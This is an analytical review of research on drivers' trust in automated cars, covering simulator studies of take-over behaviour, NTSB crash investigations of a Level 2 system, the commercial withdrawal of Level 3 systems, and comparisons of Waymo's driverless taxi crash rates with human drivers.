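A 2018 simulator experiment at the Technical University of Munich traced the effects of drivers' trust through to collisions. Forty people drove for 17 minutes on a motorway in a Level 3 car. Beforehand, the researchers gave one group information meant to raise their trust in the system and the other group information meant to lower it. Each driver then met three situations. In the first and third, the driver could safely leave the car alone, but in the second, the driver had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle. Between the situations, drivers worked on a task unrelated to driving while the researchers recorded where they looked.

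The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the trust-raised group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the task. In the critical situation, they took over 1,154 milliseconds later on average, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels 38 metres. Their minimum time-to-collision, the shortest time that separated them from hitting the obstacle, was 933 milliseconds shorter. Six drivers in the trust-raised group hit the obstacle, and none in the other group did.

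The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. If each group had 20 drivers, all six collisions would fall in the same group by chance about 2 times in 100. The size of the effect is much less certain, because even with no collisions among 20 drivers, the true collision rate in the trust-lowered group could be as high as 14%.

The experiment also varied what drivers heard about the system, not their trust directly. Drivers who have just heard about a system's weaknesses may react faster because they know what to look for, however much they trust it. People who reported more trust did look at the road less, which fits the idea that trust was responsible, but what they heard could have affected both trust and reaction time without one causing the other.

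One result conflicts with the others. According to the abstract, drivers in the trust-raised group had higher odds of overruling the car in the two harmless situations, by a factor of 3.65 in the first situation and 5 in the third. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. If 5 of 20 drivers in one group intervened, odds five times higher would mean that 12 or 13 of 20 intervened in the other. One would expect drivers who trust the car to intervene less when nothing is wrong.

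The groups may be swapped in that sentence. This is an easy mistake to make, since swapping them turns an odds ratio of 5 into one fifth. The opposite result would also fit with how the same drivers behaved otherwise. But the effect could be real, because a driver who looks up from an absorbing task may grab the wheel on seeing something unexpected. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trust-raising introduction delays necessary take-overs, but it can't be used to show that the introduction prevents needless ones.

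### Trust and where drivers look

In *Keep your scanners peeled* (2016), Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues tracked the eyes of 35 people who worked on a visually demanding task during highly automated driving in a simulator. People who reported more trust checked on the automation less often, and checking also became less frequent when trust rose during the session. The first result might arise because naturally relaxed people both report more trust and look up less. A fixed trait can't explain the change within a session, but growing familiarity with the simulator could.

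Two other experiments had similar results. In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, people who reported more trust watched the road less and paid more attention to a side task. They also had lower electrodermal activity, a measure of skin conductance that rises when people are tense. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, the high-trust group spent more time watching videos, while the low-trust group scanned the driving areas more often.

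Such a correlation could also arise if where drivers look affects their trust, since a driver watching a video sees fewer of the car's mistakes. The Munich experiment is better at ruling this out because the researchers chose which introduction each driver got, so where drivers looked could not have affected that choice.

Hergeth and colleagues suggest that gaze measures trust more directly than other behaviour does, and that a car might use it to infer its driver's trust. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that researchers already measure how often and how long people look at the part of the scene where the automation is working, and treat more looking as less trust. The review adds that glances are informative only when trust is at stake, and that attempts to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results. Researchers who use gaze to measure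 trust also cannot test whether trust affects gaze, because their measure assumes that it does.

Not every experiment finds a link between trust and monitoring. In their review of the driving literature, Ebinger and colleagues cite three studies that found a correlation and two that did not. In their own study, trust and monitoring did change together as risk changed. They describe similarly mixed results for other forms of reliance. For example, how people checked the work of an automated decision aid did not always match the trust they reported.

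Small studies and imprecise measurements could produce such a split even if the link is real. If a true correlation is $r$, and the two measures have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ (the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences between people), the correlation that researchers can expect to see is

$$r_{\text{seen}} = r\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}.$$

If the true correlation between trust and monitoring were 0.5 in size and both measures had a reliability of 0.6, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of 0.3. With 35 drivers, they would get a statistically significant result only about four times in ten. Three positive results out of five are therefore unsurprising, and the two negative ones are weak evidence that trust doesn't matter. But the five results would also fit a smaller correlation, so they don't show how much trust matters.

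### Why trust and watching can come apart

There is also reason to think that trust and monitoring really do diverge in some conditions, partly because monitoring adds to a driver's workload. In the video experiment, low-trust drivers reported higher mental load and more effort than high-trust drivers. A driver may stop watching the road because watching is tiring or a side task is engrossing, without trusting the car any more than before.

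Monitoring can also lapse through monotony. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises evidence that people struggle to stay vigilant while supervising automation, even for short periods. Their minds wander, and some pick up a phone. A driver whose attention lapses this way might sincerely report low trust in the car.

A single rating can also hide differences in how much a driver trusts each of the car's functions. A driver may answer "five" to a question about the whole system, while where they look depends on the function that matters at that moment. Ebinger and colleagues asked one question so that they could repeat it during the drive, and they acknowledge that single questions are imprecise and don't reveal the reasons for an answer. The wording also varies between experiments. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and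 colleagues asked 20 drivers how comfortable they were and used the answers to approximate trust. Some were comfortable from the start, while others took a long time to become comfortable. But a person can be uncomfortable in a simulator for reasons unrelated to the car's reliability.

Finally, rules can make drivers behave alike even when their trust differs. If the car sounds an alarm whenever the driver looks away for too long, trusting and distrusting drivers may spend the same share of time looking at the road.

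### Five drives through a simulated city

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports two simulator studies with a Level 2 car. Each person drove a 25-minute commute five times, with a day or two between drives, and could use a tablet with videos and a quiz. A camera system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period.

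In the first study, 22 drivers used a car that handled every situation until the last drive. In the second, 23 drivers used a car that reached a limit five times per drive, such as a difficult left turn, and gave them four seconds' notice to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive, both groups experienced the same malfunction. The car did not respond to a 10 km/h sign or the construction barrier behind it, while the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.79 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

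Average trust over the five drives was 3.54 among drivers whose car had no limits and 3.21 among those whose car did, a significant difference. Both groups still looked away from the road about 20% of the time. The researchers think the camera warnings may have kept the groups from differing in this. If they had inferred trust from the time spent looking away, they would have missed the difference in trust.

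Drivers who had experienced the car's limits looked at the instrument display more and reacted sooner to the malfunction. If one driver were picked at random from each group, the driver without that experience would react more slowly in about 67 of 100 such pairs. The numbers below describe what happened at the barrier.

| | Car without limits | Car with announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
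| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing a system's limits calibrates drivers' trust and improves how they intervene. The faster reactions support part of this conclusion, but a gap like the one between 8 and 4 close calls would arise by chance about one time in five.

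The evidence on trust is weaker. The two groups already differed significantly in trust before the first drive (p = 0.017), when no one had encountered a system limit, and the gap did not reliably grow over the five drives. The researchers also did not assign drivers to the groups at random. They ran the studies months apart, and 35% of the drivers in the second study drove every day, compared with 14% in the first. The second study's drivers had also practised taking over at least 20 times before the malfunction. Practice, everyday driving experience or lower trust could each explain why they reacted sooner.

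### Drivers who looked and did not act

The test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) challenge the usual assumption that a driver who watches the road will respond to what is there. The 106 participants, all Volvo Cars employees, sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car around a rural track at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo drove itself almost perfectly, but the researchers told participants to supervise it at all times.

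After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, leaving about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. The object was either a balloon car or a full garbage bag. The Volvo braked by itself in the first experiment, but drivers had to act in the other two.

The researchers tried to keep those drivers ready. Some got warnings when they looked away from the road, and others also had to keep their hands on the wheel. In the third experiment, participants had classroom training about a week beforehand that included videos of the right behaviour and examples of risks the car couldn't handle. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers who had to act (28%) still crashed while looking at the object.

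According to the researchers, these drivers understood what they saw but expected the car to deal with it. This expectation is close to what Lee and See call a belief about the automation, from which trust grows. Trust may therefore do harm without making drivers look away. Even when an eye tracker records a trusting driver as attentive, the driver can see an obstacle and expect the car to handle it.

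The 28% figure probably doesn't carry over to ordinary roads. A safety driver rode along, which may have reassured participants that someone would step in. The participants also worked for the company that made the car. And the researchers counted any contact as a crash, even with the garbage bag, which some drivers may have thought safe to run over.

In other cases, the time available limits what drivers can do, whatever they believe. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which 32 people drove a Level 2 car that reached its limits in a bend. None of them stayed in their lane. They needed time to get their hands back on the wheel, and their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. In a second scenario the car braked hard for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although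 16 had read a description like those in car manuals. Some drivers might have kept their hands on the wheel if they had trusted the car less, but they wouldn't have learned from that to press the accelerator.

Schwarz and colleagues found that drivers needed another 15 to 25 seconds after taking the wheel to return to driving normally. An experiment that records only the moment of taking over can miss the period in which the driver is in control but driving badly.

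### Predicting reliance from trust

Some engineers want a car to estimate whether its driver is about to rely on its automation, so that it can respond. This requires a model of how trust leads to reliance. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) list seven earlier models that include trust, three of them for driving. Some also include self-confidence, workload or perceived risk. Several treat reliance as a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the percentage of time the automation is on. Jeevanandam and Jain object that although trust varies by degrees, a driver at any moment either uses the automation or doesn't.

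In their model, trust changes a little every second:

$$T(k+1) = a\,T(k) + b\,d(k) + c.$$

Here $T(k)$ is trust after $k$ seconds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d(k)$ is 1 if the car is in a construction zone and 0 if it isn't. The number $a$ determines how much of the present trust carries over to the next second, $b$ is the effect of the construction zone, and $c$ is a constant. Perceived risk $R$ and workload $W$ follow equations of the same form with their own numbers. The driver uses the automation whenever at least one of three conditions holds:

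$$T > \theta_T \quad \text{or} \quad R < \theta_R \quad \text{or} \quad W > \theta_W.$$

The three thresholds differ from driver to driver.

Suppose a hypothetical driver decides whether to use the automation based on trust alone, with $a = 0.95$, $b = -0.015$, $c = 0.035$ and a threshold of 0.5. On ordinary roads, the driver's trust settles at $0.035/0.05 = 0.70$. In a long construction zone, it falls towards $0.020/0.05 = 0.40$. It drops below 0.5 after 22 seconds, and the driver switches the automation off. Once the driver leaves the zone, trust takes 8 seconds to climb back above 0.5, and the driver switches the automation on again.

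This driver's trust falls steadily for the first 21 seconds in the zone while their behaviour stays the same, and then a tiny further drop in trust changes the behaviour completely. An experiment comparing trust ratings of 0.65 and 0.55 would find no difference in reliance, while one comparing 0.55 and 0.45 would find a total difference, even though trust alone determines the decision. The other two conditions weaken the link between trust and behaviour further, because a driver with little trust may still use the automation when the road feels safe or when they have too much to do.

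Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each of 16 people aged 19 to 31, who drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city with construction zones. Participants rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their workload at intersections, and switched the automation on and off as they liked. The model matched several participants well. For most of the 16, reliance depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Workload mattered for only one, which the researchers attributed to the lack of a side task.

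The evidence that the model can predict behaviour is still thin. The researchers fitted it to each person's whole drive and tested it on the same drive, so its accuracy doesn't show how well it would forecast what someone does next. One criterion for a good fit was getting reliance right more than 80% of the time, but for a driver who leaves the automation on for 85% of the trip, always guessing "on" would meet it. The simulated car also never made a mistake, so switching the automation off could never be the right decision, and the model can't distinguish appropriate reliance from overreliance.

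### Drivers who leave the automation off

There is much less evidence on disuse than on misuse, partly because of how researchers design experiments. Nkusi and colleagues, for example, told their drivers to keep the system on as far as possible and to switch it off only if they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. Such instructions make sense in a study of monitoring, but they prevent researchers from seeing which drivers would have left the system off from the start.

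The harm from disuse is also hard to observe, because it consists of crashes that a good system would have prevented had it been on, and these are rare. By contrast, an experimenter can stage a malfunction and count collisions within minutes. According to figures in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Swedish passenger cars travel about 126 million kilometres on motorways for every crash with severe or fatal injuries. A simulator experiment in which forty drivers each cover 100 km totals 4,000 km, so at that rate researchers would have to repeat it more than 30,000 times to expect one such crash.

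The remaining evidence is mostly self-reported. In *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 277 drivers waiting at car maintenance shops in Hefei. After watching a 28-second video about automated cars, drivers rated how willing they would be to take over in situations such as heavy rain, at roadworks or when upset. Those who trusted the cars' safety less were more willing to take over. But these are intentions about a hypothetical car, and taking over in heavy rain may be wise.

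*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* comes closer to actual use because it surveyed people who already had such cars. In an online questionnaire, they reported how much they trusted and used the cars, and trust predicted use. Because both answers came from the same questionnaire, a general liking for the car could have raised both. A survey of users would also have trouble reaching people who had given up on the feature or refused to buy it.

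*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports, from interviews with Tesla drivers, that those who had experienced sudden, needless braking became more likely to switch the automation off. One driver stopped using the system for about a month after the car slowed from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on a clear Interstate in perfect weather. The driver's behaviour changed after a loss of trust, but whether this was disuse depends on how often the car would have braked like that again, which the driver had no way of knowing.

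Professional test drivers also intervene often. Feng and colleagues cite reports to the California vehicle authority for 2018, in which 64,363 of 70,165 manual interventions by Uber's drivers, about 92%, were "preventive" take-overs made out of "excessive caution". The drivers' job was to supervise an unfinished system and catch its errors. Where a missed error does far more harm than a needless intervention, that share alone doesn't show poor judgement. To call the interventions excessive, one would have to know how many of the remaining errors the drivers would have caught in time had they waited.

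## Do automated cars deliver their benefits on public roads, and does trust decide it?

Experiments can show that trust changes what drivers do, but not how much of automation's benefit people forgo as a result. Crash records, official investigations and manufacturers' decisions are better evidence of that, and the answer differs sharply between Levels 2, 3 and 4.

For safety, one formula covers the possible causes of a shortfall. Let $M$ be the distance people travel in a year, in millions of miles, and $u$ the share of it they cover with the system on. Let $h$ be the number of crashes per million miles when people drive themselves, and $a$ the number when the system is on. The system then prevents

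$$B = M\,u\,(h - a)$$

crashes a year. Trust can change $u$ at every level, because people who distrust a system leave it off or don't get in. It can change $a$ only if the person still has something to do while the car drives, as at Levels 2 and 3. Price, law and the conditions in which the system works also limit $u$, and $a$ depends on the engineering whatever anyone trusts.

### Level 2 in the crash records

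The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), which American insurers fund, reports little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes, and its president compared them to "power windows or heated seats". There were good reasons to expect fewer crashes, since drivers who use adaptive cruise control keep longer following distances and change lanes less often, and lane centring could stop a car from drifting before it reaches the line.

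The clearest data come from insurance claims for Nissan Rogues of model years 2017–19 and BMWs of 2013–17. A sister institute compared cars of each make with different equipment. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which act only in an emergency, had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. BMWs with warning and braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's Level 2 system brought no further statistically significant reduction.

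Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps that a motorway system cannot prevent. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same models and kept only the types that Level 2 might prevent. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were 49% lower with warning and braking, 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist. The rate with ProPILOT Assist was thus about 17% lower than the rate with adaptive cruise control but no ProPILOT Assist.

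Cicchino then checked whether the automation caused the reduction. If it did, the reduction should have been largest on motorways, where drivers mostly use such systems. But it was just as large on slower roads, where ProPILOT Assist does little because its lane centring works below 37 mph only behind another vehicle. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. Among the BMWs, the Level 2 system had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

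None of these data show whether the system was on when a car crashed, and most drivers switch it on only occasionally. A comparison of cars with and without the system therefore measures something like $u(h-a)/h$. If a hypothetical system cut the crash rate by 30% while it was on, and drivers used it for a tenth of their miles, the equipped cars' crash rate would fall by only 3%, which statistical noise would hide. So the records are compatible with a useful system that drivers seldom use, a system that does nothing, or one that makes attentive drivers safer and inattentive ones more dangerous. The cars in these studies are also old, and newer systems may do better. An earlier analysis of Tesla's Model S, which IIHS described in 2018, found that adding Autopilot lowered collision claims but brought no other benefit.

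### Two drivers who stopped supervising

Crash investigations can sometimes show what drivers were doing, which crash rates don't. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact in either crash.

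In San Antonio, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane at night. The Honda's driver, who died, had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment, which may be why the car was there. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). Its driver could have seen the Honda about 12 seconds before the crash, and a car ahead had just swerved around it. In the last 30 seconds, the Ford twice warned its driver after he looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for about one second and spent most of the rest looking at the centre screen, which was showing the route to a charging station. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

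In Philadelphia, at three in the morning, the driver had set her Ford to about 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, when the legal limit is 0.08, and she had probably also been using a phone. The car struck a stopped car and killed two men, one of whom had pulled over to help the other. The Ford's monitoring camera recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash, apparently because she was holding the phone in her line of sight.

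The NTSB names overreliance as a cause of both crashes, but it infers this from the drivers' behaviour. Investigators interviewed neither Ford driver, and nobody measured their trust. The NTSB defines overreliance as using automation without monitoring it properly or in situations for which it wasn't designed, so for a driver who wasn't monitoring, the finding partly describes what happened. Drivers of ordinary cars also drink and look at navigation screens, but someone steering by hand at 75 mph could hardly look away for five seconds, or some 170 metres, without leaving the lane. BlueCruise made that possible, which supports the NTSB's reading for San Antonio. The Philadelphia case is less clear because of alcohol and speed. An attentive driver at the legal limit would have had nearly eight seconds to see the stopped car, compared with about five at the speed she was going.

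The NTSB cites evidence that the San Antonio driver understood BlueCruise's functions and limitations, and attributes his inattention to complacency. Such a driver could have given sensible answers to a questionnaire about the system and still not watched the road.

He could not easily have known about one limit, however. Ford designed the car's cruise control not to slow down, at speeds above 65 mph, for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. Ford was worried that the car would mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles and brake needlessly, which could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual contains a general warning that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph rule. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect such cars' emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. Someone could drive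 thousands of miles at 70 mph behind moving traffic, see the car slow down correctly every time, and have no reason to suspect that it would treat a stationary car differently.

Drivers can't calibrate their trust to a limit that they have neither read about nor encountered. In this case, Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse", for automation that designers introduce without due regard for its users, fits at least as well as "misuse". The same is true of other design choices that the NTSB criticises, such as letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off and letting them set even the cruise control that reads speed limits to 20 mph above the limit.

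### Counting Level 2 crashes

Two crashes can't show how often drivers over-rely on automation. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of all reports, while nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each.

These counts reflect how crashes are reported more than how safe the systems are. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmit. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes. Manufacturers also don't have to report how many miles people drive with these systems on, so nobody can turn the counts into comparable rates. The NTSB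 recommended in 2017 that the government require this, and in 2020 it classified the government's response as unacceptable.

There is some evidence that people who may never have driven such a car overtrust it. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans surveyed by AAA, the American motoring association, expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive without any supervision. Owners may know better, since they have seen the car's warnings. But the survey suggests that many buyers start out expecting more than the car can do, and a driver who acts on that expectation will stop supervising.

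For Level 2 systems, trust therefore matters mostly because too much of it raises $a$, the crash rate with the system on, though nobody has measured by how much. Many drivers use these systems little, but that isn't necessarily disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. Someone who drives mainly in town has few opportunities to use a motorway system, and the crash records give no strong reason to think they are missing a safety benefit.

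### Level 3 systems that buyers did not want

Level 3 automation, unlike Level 2, gives the driver time to do something else. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems, and both left them out of revised models in 2026.

| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 40 mph (64 km/h) in the US, 95 km/h in Germany | 60 km/h |
| Roads | Motorway sections in California and Nevada; German motorways | Approved sections of German motorways, in slow traffic |
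| Light | Clear daylight only in the US | Day or night |
| Price | In the US, the hardware plus $2,500 a year | About €6,000 |
| Withdrawal | Missing from the S-Class that reached the US in 2026 | Offered from 2024 to mid-2026, then dropped with the revised 7 Series |

BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global. Its analysts put the price of such systems at €6,000 to €7,000. Auto.cz's Czech report *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* adds that, according to Post, not every customer will pay for the extra sensors and safety equipment. A Level 3 car needs backups because it can't count on its driver to deal with a fault immediately. Drive Pilot duplicates its steering, brakes, power supply and some of its sensors.

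Mercedes gave similar reasons. A spokesman told reporters that the company didn't want to offer a system with little benefit to customers (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). Mercedes had also ended its contract with the supplier of Drive Pilot's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that being too early teaches a company to work on "what the customer really wants". According to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, he intends to skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4 after 2030, although Auto.cz reports that Mercedes still plans a new Level 3 generation. A third company, Stellantis, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of its cost, the difficulty of validating it and limited interest from buyers.

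Low demand could mean that drivers distrust a car that lets them stop watching the road, or that they trust it but have little use for it. A rough calculation shows that the second explanation is sufficient. Suppose a driver spends 20 minutes a week in slow traffic on an approved motorway and keeps the car for five years. If the option costs €6,000, the driver gets 87 hours of free time at about €69 an hour. Few people would pay that much, even if they trusted the car completely. With three hours of suitable traffic a week, the cost drops to under €8 an hour, and distrust becomes a more plausible reason for not buying the option.

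Buyers' choice of Level 2 systems over Level 3 also suggests that Level 3's benefit is small. BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, and S&P Global describes strong interest in such systems. People who let a car steer itself at that speed can't be very reluctant to rely on automation. But they are still watching the road, and Level 3 requires them to trust the car enough to stop watching. Manufacturers' statements don't settle whether distrust held buyers back, because a company would rather say publicly that its product came too early than that its customers were afraid of it. Records of how often owners used Level 3 when it was available would be better evidence. An owner who has already paid for it and still drives manually through every traffic jam probably doubts the car.

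Law and liability keep the benefit small, regardless of how much drivers trust the car. While a Level 3 system is driving, the manufacturer is liable for what happens, and S&P Global's analysts say this is why manufacturers keep speeds low and conditions narrow. United Nations rules now allow 130 km/h, but each country has to adopt them, and only a few have, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. Manufacturers can introduce Level 2 much more widely because the driver remains responsible.

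It is not known whether Level 3 also makes roads safer. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that there are very few such cars. They have also mostly driven in slow traffic, where severe crashes are rare anyway. So the safety benefit that is supposed to come from drivers trusting these cars appropriately is still a prediction.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

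Driverless taxis operate at Level 4, and one company, Waymo, has driven enough miles to compare with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July 2026 preprint submitted to a journal, compares Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers in the same places between 2021 and 2024. The three researchers work for IIHS.

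The main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Until 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. So the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the taxis' exposed sensors. This reduced 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from several companies to 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The judgements are subjective, but they fit the other information in the reports, which show that the police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. The researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's crash count.

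The table gives crashes per million miles on roads other than motorways. A rate ratio of 0.32 means Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Car runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle runs into the car from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
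| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

The overall difference is far too large to be luck. The absence of deaths is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over Waymo's 50 million miles, and at that rate there is a one in three chance of seeing none.

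The results also vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure comes from 25 crashes, so the true reduction there could be from about 4% to 56%. In Austin the rates were about equal, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when automated taxis replace the drivers now on the road, but it doesn't show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

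The peer-reviewed comparisons come largely from Waymo itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* and covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than among human drivers. Waymo has since published figures for 170 million miles. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 85% fewer with cyclists.

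Waymo's cyclist figures look much better than the ratio of 1.19 in the IIHS study. Both results could be right, because Waymo counted crashes with injuries and IIHS counted any that a person would have reported. Three crashes are also too few to tell a large reduction from an increase. The studies agree on the overall crash rate, which is reassuring because their methods differ. Their shared weakness is that both rely on Waymo's published mileage, but Waymo would have had to overstate it threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one.

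These results can't be generalized to other companies. Cruise, General Motors' former taxi subsidiary, had 41 reportable crashes while operating without a driver, but it never published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Why a passenger's trust doesn't make the trip safer

A Level 4 passenger does not have to supervise the car or respond to take-over requests, so a terrified passenger and a sleeping one have the same chance of a crash. The $a$ in the formula therefore no longer depends on the user's trust. Passengers can still affect how badly a crash hurts them, and in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, at least one person was not wearing a seat belt. Waymo also employs remote assistants who help its cars, so some questions about human reliance now concern the company's staff instead of the passenger.

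Trust does affect whether people ride in automated cars, and surveys suggest that most Americans would rather not. In AAA's 2017 survey, 78% were afraid of riding in a self-driving car (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). In AAA's January 2025 survey of more than 1,000 drivers, 61% were nervous about it, down from 66% a year earlier (F&I and Showroom, 2025, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*), and 13% would trust such a car, up from 9% (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). If the 2024 and 2025 samples were about the same size, these changes are slightly larger than sampling error would produce.

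The survey asked about self-driving vehicles in general, while the crash data cover one company in four cities. A person who knew the data could reasonably trust a Waymo in Phoenix but not an unknown brand elsewhere, so low trust despite the good safety record is not necessarily disuse. A spokesman for AAA in Idaho points out that most people have never seen a fully autonomous vehicle and expects experience to calm some of their fears. His expectation fits the simulator evidence that trust rises with uneventful use, but people who are afraid to ride won't get that experience.

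Waymo's service has grown despite public fear of automated cars. According to eWeek, it went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. The metropolitan areas it served have several million adults between them, so the 13% who said in the survey that they would trust such a car could have taken all of those rides. The majority's fear will matter only when Waymo wants to serve a much larger part of the population.

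Waymo still drives too few miles to prevent many crashes. At the human rate, its 50 million miles would have produced about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64, so the cars prevented roughly 139. Human drivers had about 900,000 reportable crashes on the same kinds of roads in the same period, and Waymo's share of the miles was about 0.02%. Raising that share depends on how many cars the company can build and which cities and roads it can serve. None of the driverless cars in the study used motorways, for example.

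More taxi trips might also bring more traffic. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo cars spend almost 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. At a rate ratio of 0.32, miles per trip would have to triple to cancel the reduction in crashes. At San Francisco's ratio of 0.65, an increase of about 54% would be enough. Streetsblog also objects that crash counts leave out cars that park in bike lanes, pass stopped school buses or block emergency vehicles.

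Public trust can also affect Level 4 after crashes. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Passengers' willingness to ride had little to do with either closure. According to Auto.cz, General Motors cited time, cost and competition when it stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, so lost confidence was at most one of several reasons. The NTSB is now investigating a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

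### Which limits come from trust

Trust affects safety most directly at Level 2. More trust would not obviously make driving safer there, because crash data have not yet shown a large benefit from Level 2 systems. Better-calibrated trust might, but drivers can calibrate their trust only to limits that the manufacturer discloses or that they discover while driving.

The first Level 3 systems had little potential benefit. Even drivers with perfectly calibrated trust would have paid thousands of euros for a system they could use only in slow traffic on a few roads. The obstacles were cost, liability and national law. A taxi company can spread the cost of similar equipment over a whole day's driving, which is one reason Level 4 has grown commercially while Level 3 has shrunk.

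The potential benefit of Level 4 cars looks large, and trust affects only how many people get it. For now, the supply of cars and the areas they serve limit the number of trips more than fear does. Fear could become the larger limit if the service spreads to people who now say they would never ride.

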